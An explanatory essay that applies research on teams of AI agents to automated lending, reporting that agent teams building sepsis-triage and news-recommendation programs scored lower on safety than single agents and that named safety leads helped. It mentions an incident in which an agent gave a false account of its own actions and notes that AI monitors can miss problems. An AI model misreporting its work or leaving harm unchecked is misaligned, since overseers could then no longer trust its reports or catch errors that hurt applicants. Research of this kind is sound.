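In the divided system, the document subagent's task is to extract an income figure. For the applicant whose regular shift allowance the agent left out, it reports €2,200. The affordability model uses that figure without checking it. The orchestrator confirms that all the results have arrived, and the loan officer sees a list of completed checks. The applicant's bank statements show monthly salary payments too high for the reported income, but nobody is assigned to compare the two.

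The term "diffusion of responsibility" comes from psychological research on emergencies, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether something similar happens in teams of AI agents.

In the main task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Among 100 patients, reaching the target meant treating 27 with sepsis, and even if the program discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, so it showed how the agents had settled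 the conflict.

A single agent wrote the whole program in one version. In the other, a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. A second task had the same structure but concerned news recommendations, where the articles with the most views were mostly misinformation. The table shows how far the team's safety score fell below the single agent's, in percentage points:

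| Model | Sepsis | News recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A lender therefore cannot assume that a better model will fix the problem, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

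To find out how much of the gap was due to diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 percentage points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so they explain about 84 per cent of the gap.

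On the news task, these behaviours explained only 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Even the 84 per cent does not prove cause, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the other task, but at most a minor one for the news task.

### Why a named lead helped more than discussion

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways to close the gap. A group chat helped the two strongest models somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Neither mutual review, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, nor telling all eight coding agents that each was personally responsible for safety worked reliably.

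A likely reason is that an agent could join a chat or approve a colleague's module without running the finished program. In another version, coding agents had to report any safety concern to the project manager, but this could not surface problems that no agent had looked for. In the ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed harm in about 27 per cent of sepsis runs and only 7 per cent of news runs.

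Some teams had a safety lead, one coding agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. These teams tested the complete sepsis program and fixed problems much as a single agent would. A safety specification that the project manager wrote and shared before dividing the work barely changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts.

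The two worked best together. On the sepsis task, the combination raised the team's score by 31.8 points, more than enough to match a single agent. On the news task, it gained 8.5 of the 12.4 points needed to match a single agent, while the lead alone made no clear difference. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead also raised teams running Opus 4.1 above the single agent's level.

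*Worse Together* helps show when a lead agent is useful. Adding one to the teams with a shared computing budget improved their results, because nobody had been setting priorities. But giving one agent sole control of checkout barely helped with the group orders, because the problem there was unread messages, and even a lead with full authority can't act on a warning that doesn't reach it.

For the lender, the equivalent would be a loan officer who is responsible for the whole application and can reopen any step, and a written policy given to every subagent. The policy could require income to match the bank statements and forbid refusals based on a score with a warning attached. A lead agent could run these checks on every application under the officer's supervision.

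### What agents can do better than people

A chain of people would not necessarily do better. People also forget warnings and assume that a colleague has checked, and they usually leave fewer records for an investigator. Srinivasan and colleagues could count how often any agent tested the program because they had complete transcripts. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegation to machines may leave more evidence than delegation to people, though they did not test this.

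The software around the agents has to produce the record, since the agent in OpenAI's second incident gave a false account of its own actions. Someone also has to read that record. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI flagged two incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

The best evidence that agents can apply checks uniformly comes from the clinic. The success rate of Opus 5's team rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent when every agent received the same instructions, including one to book urgent patients before ending the call. The coordinator had reached 84.3 per cent without those instructions. Delegation therefore need not make results worse, at least when someone has already studied the failures and written rules to prevent them.

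Uniformity also spreads mistakes. A loan officer who misreads one shift allowance harms one applicant, while an agent with a wrong rule about allowances harms every applicant who receives an allowance. But the agent's mistake is easier to find, because it will probably recur whenever an auditor submits a similar payslip.

There is much less evidence that agents refer the right cases to people. Neither team study tested referral to a human, and the low rates at which teams noticed harm are not encouraging. OpenAI offers developers automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour, but its *Misalignment monitoring* guide warns that the monitoring can miss problems and recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions. An alert may also come after the action is complete, and OpenAI notes that stopping a request does not undo what the agent has already done. A refusal letter should therefore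 not go out until the check finishes.

### How far the results carry over to loans and jobs

The sepsis experiment most closely resembles a lender having a team of agents build or reconfigure its loan process. A fault nobody tests for would then affect every later applicant. The resemblance is weaker once the system is running, because its subagents repeat the same few steps thousands of times and the lender can fix the order of those steps in advance.

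Harm is also harder to discover in credit and hiring. The agents in the sepsis task had 400 patient records marked with the correct diagnosis, so they could test how many cases they had missed. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a recruiter never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed, so a safety lead would have less evidence to work with. Factual mistakes are an exception, because anyone can compare a reported income with the payslip.

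*Aligning AI Teams* covers only Anthropic's models, and none of these studies measured wrongful refusals or rejections. A lender could run its own comparison by sending 200 fictitious applications, each with a planted warning, through a single agent and then through the orchestrator and its subagents, and counting the warnings that reach the loan officer each time. If the single agent delivered 180 and the team only 130, the lender would have good reason to keep the work with one agent until it had fixed the handoffs between agents.
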